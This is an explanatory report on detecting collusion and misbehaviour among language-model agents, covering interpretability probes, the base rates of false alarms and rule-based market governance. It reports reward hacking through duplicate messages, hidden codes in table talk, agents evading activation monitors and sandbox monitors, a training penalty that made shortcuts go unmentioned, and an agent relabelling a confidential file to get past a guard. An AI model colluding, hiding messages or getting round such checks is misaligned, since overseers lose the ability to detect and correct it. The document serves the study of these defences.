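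With plain instructions, the groups' joint behaviour carried extra information about the next round, but the agents coordinated little towards the target. Giving each agent a personality made them behave in consistently different ways. Their differences complemented one another in reaching the goal only when Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites these results to argue that researchers should run such tests before describing a group as more than the sum of its parts.

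The measures can show an overseer that agents' actions fit together, but not whether the agents communicated or whether the coordination is harmful. Two agents that follow the same clock, for example, could produce the red-and-blue pattern without communicating. Someone has to choose V in advance, and a poor choice can hide the pattern. Short records tend to inflate the scores, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data. The number of combinations also grows quickly with group size. A group of 1,200 agents contains about 287 million triplets, so an operator could test only a sample.

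### Watching a model learn to negotiate

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that nobody had thought to search for, whereas the methods described so far mostly look for something specific. They studied the training of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. Two training runs produced 6,400 game records.

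The researchers analysed the records in two ways. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 used a chain of AI summaries to suggest how the agent's behaviour had changed during training. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which match a recognisable idea such as "royal titles". A language model then grouped related features. The activations came from a different model, Gemma 3, as it read the records, so the method needs only text and would also work for agents whose internals are closed to outsiders.

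Both methods produced descriptions of how the agent changed, such as "uses more imperial language later in training". Three developers of the training environment judged whether each description was worth exploring. They approved 90 per cent of the descriptions from the summaries, 85 per cent from grouped features and 63 per cent from single features.

The researchers then tested whether the descriptions were useful. Thirty-two people saw pairs of short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and had to pick the later one, with or without a description. Accuracy improved with 7 of the 12 descriptions from grouped features, but with only 1 of the 6 from summaries. The best description raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about diplomacy in foreign languages lowered it by 28.

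Several of the pairs for the foreign-language description contained no foreign language, so people looking for it may have ignored clues they would otherwise have used. Other features were too subtle to recognise in a brief excerpt. The summaries described strategies that unfold over a whole game, which a 250-token excerpt rarely shows. Yan and colleagues think people might do better with longer passages. There were only 277 responses for 18 descriptions, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, the developers had liked the summaries best, which suggests an operator shouldn't judge a monitoring tool by how convincing its reports sound.

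One of the two training runs failed, and a feature linked to correctly ending a turn differed between the runs at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. Another feature exposed reward hacking. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases of the game, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both behaviors. An overseer who checked only the rewarded action would have missed the duplicate diary entries.

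### How long text will stay informative

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of language-model agents are unusually easy to study because they interact in ordinary language, whereas systems complex enough to do interesting things are usually hard to inspect. An observer can read how a custom spreads, examine the files that agents leave for one another, and ask an agent why it did something. The July incident supports this view, since the agents discussed their plans and doubts openly. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing interpretability techniques were made for static models and suit agents poorly, which makes readable messages even more valuable.

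Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that agents' accounts of themselves can be incomplete or deceptive, and recommend comparing them with other evidence. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose long conversations in which a model helps people understand it. They consider this less suitable for high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive, but add that a deceptive model would find it hard to stay consistent under long questioning. An investigator could also question the agents in a group separately and compare their accounts. This works less well with copies of one model, which may give the same false account without communicating.

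Agents' messages may also become harder to read. The July agents used shorthand such as HOLD and "poisoned", which a newcomer could work out from the surrounding messages. Training could produce a denser code, even if nobody intends to hide anything. If it rewards agents for finishing quickly or penalizes long messages, they have a reason to drop every word that only a person would need.

Agents can also communicate without words. In experimental systems, one model passes its internal activations directly to another, so the messages contain no text for a person to read. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The receiving model may use only a small part of that, but developers have a reason to try this method because it could save time.

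An agent's private reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

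This trend may be hard to avoid. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing out their reasoning closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. If so, developers can't easily prevent the trend by changing only the later stages, because this ability comes with making the model better.

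Developers can also make reasoning less informative by accident. Google described one case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. On its own, the first change could easily have passed for an improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

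Messages between agents may stay readable for longer than private reasoning, because the recipient has to understand them. Agents from different companies have no common code at first and can't easily exchange activations if their models differ, so they have good reason to use ordinary language. Copies of one model inside a single company don't need to, so their messages are likely to become unreadable first. But the company can require them to use plain language if it is willing to accept slower agents.

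## Reading the models' internals to detect collusion

Agents can hide a plan in messages that anyone can read. Suppose two gamblers agree on a code before playing blackjack. One keeps track of the cards while making small talk that sounds innocent to everyone else at the table. A question means the remaining cards are bad, a plain remark means they are average, and an enthusiastic remark means they are good. The other gambler bets accordingly.

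In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play this game. In each of 20 games, two agents privately invented a new code and then played alongside two honest agents. The researchers also ran 20 games with only honest players and asked other models to find the colluding games by reading the table talk.

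| Model reading the table talk | Colluding games flagged (of 20) | Honest games flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, told to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples of a different kind of collusion | 11 | 0 |
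| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |

A strong model could find the signals once it had seen examples of the same trick, but an operator rarely knows the trick in advance. In theory, agents can also make a hidden message statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, so no reader could find it.

Colluders can also keep quiet. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) studied committees of agents in which some members had secret instructions to push a particular option. In 57 per cent of the attempts at collusion, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. The researchers built the best detector they could from every member's public position in every round. With its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of honest committees, it caught only 5 per cent of the attempts.

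### How a probe works

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, might reveal collusion that its text doesn't. A probe is a small classifier used to look for a property, such as deception, in those numbers.

To build one, Rose and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each agent's public messages. In Qwen3-32B, that gives 5,120 numbers for each layer of the network, and they used five layers from the middle. They labelled each list of numbers "colluder" or "honest". A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then found a weight for each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents. A new agent's score is the same weighted sum:

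s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

The z's are the agent's activations, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The d's are the weights. For example, with only two activations and weights of 0.8 and −0.6, an agent with rescaled activations of 2 and 1 scores 1.0, and one with 0.5 and 1.5 scores −0.5.

The method finds whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be collusion. As a check, the researchers trained another probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents. That probe did no better than chance, so the method doesn't find differences where there are none. But the colluders and honest agents differed in more than their behaviour, which later proved very important.

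### Why a group needs more than one score

An operator with a score for every agent still has to decide whether any of the agents are colluding. Rose and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, that no agents collude or that some unknown subgroup of at least two does. A group of four agents contains 11 such subgroups, and a group of 20 contains more than a million.

Suppose the operator suspects one particular subgroup G and knows how scores are distributed with and without collusion. The best test is then the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the observed scores if G colludes by their probability if nobody does. No other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more collusion. When the subgroup is unknown, the operator can calculate this ratio for every subgroup and take the largest, which gives the generalised likelihood ratio:

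Λ = max over G of [p(scores if G colludes) / p(scores if nobody colludes)]

Another option is to average the ratios over all subgroups. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every possible subgroup, and they doubt one exists, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how much each one's score rises.

A toy case with four agents shows why. Suppose honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three rules: the highest score, the average score, and the "split", which is the average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two. Each rule's threshold gives false alarms in 1 per cent of honest groups.

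| The four agents' scores | Highest (alarm above 2.81) | Average (alarm above 1.16) | Split (alarm above 2.93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | **3.2** | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1.7, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.7 | **1.55** | 0.20 |
| 2.3, 2.1, −0.8, −0.9 | 2.3 | 0.68 | **3.05** |

Each rule raises an alarm (in bold) for a group that the other two miss. The highest score works best if one colluder stands out, and the average works best if everyone's score is slightly raised. The generalised likelihood ratio reduces to the split when the operator knows that two of the four collude but not which two. Running all three rules together would catch all three groups but could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 3 per cent.

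The average becomes much less useful in large groups. If two colluders each score 4 points above normal, they raise the average of four agents by 2 points but the average of 100 agents by only 0.08, which is less than the average varies by chance. The highest score remains more useful, because its threshold rises only to about 4.26 for a group of 1,000.

An operator also doesn't have to test every subgroup, because the most suspicious subgroup of any size consists of the agents with the highest scores. A monitor for 1,200 agents can sort the scores and then compare only 1,199 subgroups, one of each size. Mohsin and Rahman use this shortcut in a monitor that doesn't need to know how many agents collude.

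### Results on instructed and uninstructed collusion

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on their benchmark, NARCBench, which has three parts. CORE consists of 50 committee decisions in which two of the four members have secret instructions to push the worse option. In one, a hospital committee must choose who receives a liver, and two members know that the hospital's largest financial donor wants the patient with the worse prognosis to get it. TRANSFER covers six other kinds of work. For example, a developer submits code with a hidden security flaw, and a complicit reviewer comments only on cosmetic points. STEGO is the blackjack game.

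The researchers trained the probes on CORE alone. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding group a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the lowest and highest results among five ways of combining the agents' data.

| Model | CORE | TRANSFER | STEGO |
|---|---|---|---|
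| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

On the blackjack game, the best method scored 0.99 or 1.00 with every model, although the probes had not been trained on any card game. Most of the text readers failed on this task.

But an operator would have to choose the method without knowing the answers. With GPT-OSS-20B, measuring how similar the agents' activations were to one another gave 0.99 on blackjack, while the split gave 0.40, which is worse than guessing. With Qwen3-32B, the similarity measure gave only 0.48 on TRANSFER, where the split was the best method.

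A method with a high AUROC can also miss most colluding groups when few false alarms are allowed. On TRANSFER, the best method caught only 38 per cent of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. TRANSFER has only 36 honest runs, so a 1 per cent limit allows no false alarms among them, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8 per cent.

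The hardest test was detecting collusion that nobody had asked for. Rose and colleagues used a setting in which two agents check each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault cuts their messages too short for a proper check. The researchers judged that at least one agent behaved collusively in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' explanations and found that they stated the collusion in only 2 of those 229. The best of the five detection methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than chance. The researchers aren't sure that the agents colluded deliberately, and some may just have used poor judgement.

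Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on other episodes from the same kind of setting. It scored 0.50, while a simple word-counting program scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their messages. So it isn't clear how often uninstructed collusion goes unmentioned in agents' messages, but neither study found a probe that detects uninstructed collusion well.

Rose and colleagues also tried to reproduce part of the July incident, in which agents shared solutions on a message board. Across 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution, too few to show whether a probe would have detected the sharing.

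### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

In NARCBench, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents are instructed to collude. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, without detecting anything about what the agent decided to do. Rose and colleagues varied the wording so that the probe couldn't rely on a particular phrase. But each colluder still processed the instruction, so the instruction could affect the activations however it was worded.

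To separate the two explanations, Mohsin and Rahman created a benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, played mostly by Qwen3-14B. Some agents received the same secret instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along with it, and then refused in the private channel. A collusion detector should score these refusers lower than the colluders.

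The published NARCBench method did not distinguish colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. AcMAS, a detector that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Its code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step. Their version flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers, but only 19 per cent of agents with no extra instructions. Both methods could identify the agents that had received a secret instruction, but not which of them had followed it.

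Mohsin and Rahman then trained their own probe, with refusers among the honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. However, the refusers' prompt contained that one extra sentence, which the probe might have been detecting. So the researchers deleted the instruction, the extra sentence and the private messages, then ran the agents' public messages through the model again and rescored them. The AUROC fell to 0.61. The same test gave AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80 on code reviews and on two larger models, so the instruction accounts for most but not all of the signal.

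Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the probe had never been trained on discussions without the instruction. A different comparison avoids that problem. Some groups of colluders received the instruction but never acted on it, meaning they made no private deal and did not all vote for the chosen option. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the probe still flagged 59 per cent of those groups, compared with 90 per cent of the groups that acted and 5 per cent of the groups with refusers.

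The timing of the test can inflate results too. NARCBench scores its committee discussions after the vote, and it counts a run as collusion only if the colluders voted for their assigned option. Mohsin and Rahman showed that a rule with no access to the model, "flag the committee if anyone voted for that option", reaches an AUROC of 0.990. This rule can't be used before the vote. Language models that read the discussions scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. A fair test therefore has to score every attempt, including the failures, before the outcome is known. An alarm is also most useful then, because the operator can still stop the decision.

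If a test is badly designed, trivial details can be enough to identify colluders. A program given only the length, number and order of an agent's messages and the size of the committee separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC was only 0.54, close to chance, when separating colluders from agents that had refused to collude.

### What remains after the controls

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving some members of each group the same secret instruction, followed by "whether you go along is your decision". By their main count, 1,802 of these agents joined in and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell the two apart can't do so by detecting the instruction, because all of these agents received it.

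In another test, the researchers removed the instruction. They trained one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly, and gave both copies the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the worse option 96 per cent of the time, and the other copy never did.

| Comparison (AUROC) | Probe trained on instructed agents | Probe trained on free choices |
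|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join against agents that chose to refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusive training against honest training | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The 0.73 result is well above chance and is the best evidence that the activations contain information about the decision. But the free-choice probe works poorly as an alarm. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the best version caught 45 per cent of attempts, and training it on more examples did not help. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private, so it partly detects agreement of any kind.

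The results on collusive training are weaker than they look. At the threshold set on the earlier committees, the probe trained on instructed agents flagged every group with the collusive copy, but also 21 per cent of groups with the honest copy. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the collusive groups. Both probes might also be detecting traces of the training replies' style instead of a goal.

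Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the model uses the pattern that their probe detects. When they erased it from colluders' activations while the agents were writing, collusion succeeded 26 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent. Erasing a random pattern did not have this effect. But adding the probe's pattern to refusers did not make them collude. The researchers think the probe mostly detects a collusive goal that the agent has not rejected, and that the decision to act contributes only a small part of the signal.

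Such a probe can still be useful, but not where the operator can read the instruction in the agents' prompts. It would help more if an attacker had planted the instruction in a document, or if someone had trained the goal into the model. Neither was true of the July agents, which nobody had told to work together. Detectors have done worst on this kind of uninstructed collusion.

Agents may also try to defeat the monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87 to 71 per cent. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55 per cent. Most of the loss came from a general drop in the monitor's scores, and lowering the threshold recovered much of it. But these agents had only a sentence of warning. Mohsin and Rahman did not train agents to evade the monitor, which would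 be a harder test.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 groups of agents, and one group in 1,000 colludes. A monitor like the free-choice probe, which catches 45 per cent of colluding groups and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, would flag 45 of the 100 colluding groups and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, or about 4 per cent, would be real.

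| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 45%, with 1% false alarms | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| Catches 100%, with 1% false alarms | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches 24%, with 0.1% false alarms | 24 | 100 | 19% |

Even if a monitor caught every colluding group, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false at the same false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman's probe can also run with the stricter threshold in the last row, which makes each alarm more likely to be correct but misses three quarters of the collusion.

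Whether 4 per cent is good enough depends on what the operator does with an alarm. If alarms shut groups down automatically, they will stop 22 honest groups for every colluding one. If an alarm only sends the group's records to a person, the operator can find 45 colluding groups by checking 1,044 groups instead of 100,000. Alarms are much more reliable for groups already under suspicion. If one in ten of those groups colludes, 83 per cent of the alarms are real.

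These figures assume that the false-alarm rate stays at 1 per cent, but it can change when the agents' work changes. When Mohsin and Rahman applied a threshold from committee discussions to code reviews, the rate rose to 2.5 per cent. It rose to 4 per cent when they applied a threshold from code reviews to committee discussions. At that rate, only about 1 alarm in 90 would be real. An operator can reset the threshold using records of ordinary work, without any examples of collusion, but must be confident that the ordinary work was honest.

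Gathering evidence over several rounds could reduce the errors, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With 100 independent checks, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest group has a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one. Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit this risk. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplies it after each round by a number that reflects the new evidence, and raises an alarm if the total reaches 100. If the multiplier averages no more than 1 for honest groups, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. If each round of collusion doubled the total, the monitor would raise an alarm after seven rounds. The researchers have not yet tested this at scale.

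### Who can read the activations

Running a probe requires access to the model while it runs, or to its weights (the numbers set by training) and a complete record of the text, which are enough to recompute the activations. A company that runs an open model has this access, but one that rents a closed model over the internet would need the provider to run the probe. Each model also needs its own probe, because activations in different models don't correspond to one another and may differ in length.

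A company that owns every model involved may still not read their internals. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the outside investigators' 91-page report on the July incident never mentions activations, though the investigators had no access to the main model.

Companies that study their models' internals closely are cautious about relying on what they find there. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work likely to produce results within about 18 months. One reason is the trend, described earlier, towards reasoning that models don't write down. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary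 line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar shift towards practical problems at Google DeepMind.

Probes also don't explain how collusion arises. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) proposes tracing how information from one agent's message passes through another agent's network, for example by finding the components that copy harmful content. A developer could then weaken those components without preventing useful cooperation. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

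None of this helps a company with agents it doesn't own. If a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent use models from different providers, no single party can compute scores for both. A provider is unlikely to hand over its weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. It could run its own probe and share only the score, but the other side would have to trust that score, and the two providers would need a common scale to combine their results. A competition authority investigating tacit price collusion would also have to deal with pricing agents that may never have been told to collude.

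## Rules enforced by the environment instead of the agent

A marketplace operator usually can't inspect the internals of the agents that trade there, but can see what they sell and at what price, and can decide what happens to them next. Many proposals for governing agents therefore leave the models alone and change the rules of the environment, so that agents either can't break a rule or lose more than they gain by breaking it. In principle, this works even if the agents are neither honest nor well-meaning.

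The idea is older than language models. In 1995 the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for artificial agents. A designer imposes a few restrictions in advance and otherwise lets the agents plan freely, much as drivers go where they like but keep to one side of the road. Researchers later built electronic institutions, software that sits between agents and fixes which roles they can take and which messages they can send at each stage of a process such as an auction. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes human communities that kept fisheries, forests and irrigation systems going for generations by watching one another and punishing rule-breakers, lightly at first. In 1995 Sue Crawford and Ostrom published a standard grammar for writing such rules, which software for governing AI agents now uses.

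### Preventing, punishing and revising

Suppose a company forbids its agents to send confidential files to outside firms. It can make the act impossible by passing every transfer through a program that rejects forbidden ones, which researchers call regimentation. Or it can use enforcement, letting transfers through, checking the records later and punishing whoever broke the rule. If neither works, somebody has to change the rule, which is called meta-governance.

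Prevention works well when a program can immediately check whether an act breaks the rule. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining settlement in which a central ledger checks every attempted act against the true state of the world. When the researchers fed false information to inhabitants that trusted its source, the inhabitants made 5,455 invalid attempts, and the ledger blocked them all. The inhabitants did not learn from these refusals, and they wasted about 900 actions per run on the same falsehood. None of them tried to get around the ledger, which would have been a harder test.

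A program that prevents forbidden acts also has to check the right record. In a test reported in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), an agent at a firm called Alpha had a confidential file and a choice of two specialists. The specialist at another firm, Beta, offered a better result, but Alpha's rule barred sending the file out without approval. One guard program checked the file's current permission. In 96 runs, an ordinary step such as relabelling the file could change that permission to "allowed", and the agent sent the file to Beta in 22 of them. A guard that checked the file's original restriction and any later approval allowed no violations. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations. In one run, it identified that the rule blocked the transfer, relabelled the file and then sent it, though nobody had told it to look for a loophole.

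Blocking an action doesn't have to end the task. Across all of Abdullah X's scenarios, the better guard stopped at least one forbidden attempt in 51 of 384 runs, and in 44 of those the agent went on to finish the task by a permitted route.

Tacit collusion is harder to prevent because each act is legal by itself. In the duopoly described earlier, no program could reject a firm's choice to make 22.5 units instead of 30 without setting every seller's output. The market's operator has to look for a pattern over many rounds and penalize it.

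### How a governance graph works

A governance graph is a public, machine-readable file that lists the states an agent can be in, the permitted moves between them and the consequences of each. The theoretical paper *Institutional AI* argues for this approach because capable agents may treat written instructions as optional when those instructions conflict with their goals. It follows, on this argument, that designers should ask which environments make compliance an agent's best choice. A companion experiment with the same main title (January 2026) built a five-state graph for a simulated market.

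| State | Consequence for the firm | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warning | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loses 35, 75 or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Sustained improvement, or a credit earned by it |
| Suspended | Makes nothing for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | A short trial period after a fine | The trial ends without new problems |

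After each round, a program called the Oracle examines the firms' public output for four signs of collusion: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, firms' outputs staying unusually close for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on a single product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. If the signs are strong enough, it opens a case and attaches the evidence.

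Each rule follows Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, which states who must do what, under which condition, and the penalty for breaking the rule (the "or else"). For example, a firm must choose its quantities independently, and if the Oracle finds evidence of collusion, the firm moves from Active to Warning. A second program, the Controller, carries out the move only if the file permits it. The Controller can't move a firm directly from Active to Suspended or impose a penalty that the file doesn't list.

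The graph also gives a firm a reason to stop colluding after a fine. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level, but a firm gets no relief while one seller still dominates.

Every case, penalty and change of state goes into a log that the programs can add to but not edit. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the rule file, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file, so an auditor can confirm which rules applied to each penalty. The auditor could also detect a deleted entry, but only if each entry contained a fingerprint of the one before it.

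The agents learn their status from a notice at the start of each round. In one run, both firms were under review by round 5, and one had learned that it had completed one clean round and needed one more for relief. In another run, a firm managed by GPT-5 Mini was still losing all of its profit in round 25 and had paid $3,028.20 in fines.

### A test in a simulated market

The experiment had two firms selling two products, and each firm's agent was told to maximise the firm's long-run profit. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each taking one product and leaving the other to its rival. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no governance, the second included a written ban on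 collusion in the agents' instructions, and the third had the governance graph in force.

The researchers measured market division in two ways. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. If one firm sells 80 per cent of it and the other sells 20 per cent, concentration is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products divided by its average. A firm that makes 80 units of one product and 20 of the other scores 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. The researchers compared both measures with the levels they calculated for competing firms, then combined them into a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

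| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. Compared with no governance, the graph's effect was 1.28 on the collusion score, 1.05 on concentration and 1.51 on specialisation. Compared with the written ban, the effects were 1.21, 0.92 and 1.50. The collusion score fell in all six pairs of models.

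The graph worked through actual penalties as well as the threat of them. Across the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no penalties. Many agents evidently changed course only after being fined, and some never changed course at all.

The written ban prohibited "market division" and warned that decisions might be monitored, but agents that ignored it faced no penalty, and dividing the market was still profitable. The ban's effect also varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

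Written rules can work much better than this. In Abdullah X's experiment, agents broke the confidentiality rule in 46 of 384 runs when nobody told them about it, in 27 when they had a brief version, and in none when they had a detailed one. The detailed version listed the likely excuses, stating for example that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, and included instructions on what to do instead. An agent can easily tell whether it is about to send a file to another firm, but it may find it much harder to tell whether its output over the past ten rounds amounts to dividing a market, especially when its main instruction is to maximise profit.

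The market experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices also gave agents feedback on their performance every round and advice to diversify, and no condition included those notices without the penalties. A written ban with the same feedback might have done better.

A larger problem is that the Oracle monitors the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers use to score the result. Two firms could do well on both measures and still collude by splitting every product equally and making too little of each. In the earlier duopoly, concentration is 0.5 whether the firms compete or collude. The Oracle's check for unusually similar outputs wouldn't separate the two cases either, because the firms' outputs are identical in both. Total profit did fall by 16 per cent under the graph, which suggests more competition, but the fines account for some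 of that fall.

### How large a fine has to be

As with the spot checks on inflated grades, a fine deters collusion only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. *Institutional AI* writes this as

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion per round, p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the size of the penalty. In the earlier duopoly, collusion adds 112.5 per round to each firm's profit. If the market catches it one time in five, the fine must exceed 112.5 ÷ 0.2 = 562.5, or more than half of the 1,012.5 that a colluding firm earns in a round. The graph's lowest fine, 35 per cent of profit, would be too small at that rate of detection, while its middle fine of 75 per cent would be large enough.

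The formula does not account for wrongful fines. If the market also fines honest firms 5 per cent of the time, a fine of 562.5 costs each of them about 28 per round, or 3 per cent of their profit. The fine also no longer deters collusion, because a firm that starts colluding raises its chance of being fined only from 5 to 20 per cent. Its expected fines rise by 84 per round, less than the 112.5 it gains. If q is the chance of fining an honest firm, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q)S ≥ Δπ.

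| Chance of fining a colluding firm | Chance of fining an honest firm | Smallest fine that deters | Honest firm's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 562.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 750 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 5% | 250 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 1% | 142 | 1.4 |

Better detection allows smaller fines and means fewer honest firms are fined by mistake. Larger fines can compensate for poor detection only up to a point, because a firm can't pay more than it has and honest firms may leave a market where they keep being fined. If the detector flags honest firms as often as colluding ones, no fine is large enough to deter collusion.

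All of this assumes that the agent, or whoever sets it up, responds to expected costs and that somebody pays them. A fine does little to deter an agent that can disappear and return under a new name, so enforcement depends on identifiers that tie agents to their owners.

### The same agents under different rules

The details of a rule can matter as much as whether one exists. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) measures this by changing only one rule while keeping the agents and their task the same. Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have up to three rounds to contribute a set amount to a common fund. If the fund is short after a round, the rule determines which agent is eliminated. Elimination represents shutting an agent down or cutting its resources. If the fund is still short at the end, all remaining agents are eliminated. Chen tested five rules on seven models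 in 228 situations (19 ways of dividing the resources, each with 12 target amounts), running 33,924 games in total.

The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for four of the models.

| Model | Nobody until the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
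| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Changing the rule moved this share by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator therefore can't keep the same rule when the agents' owners switch models.

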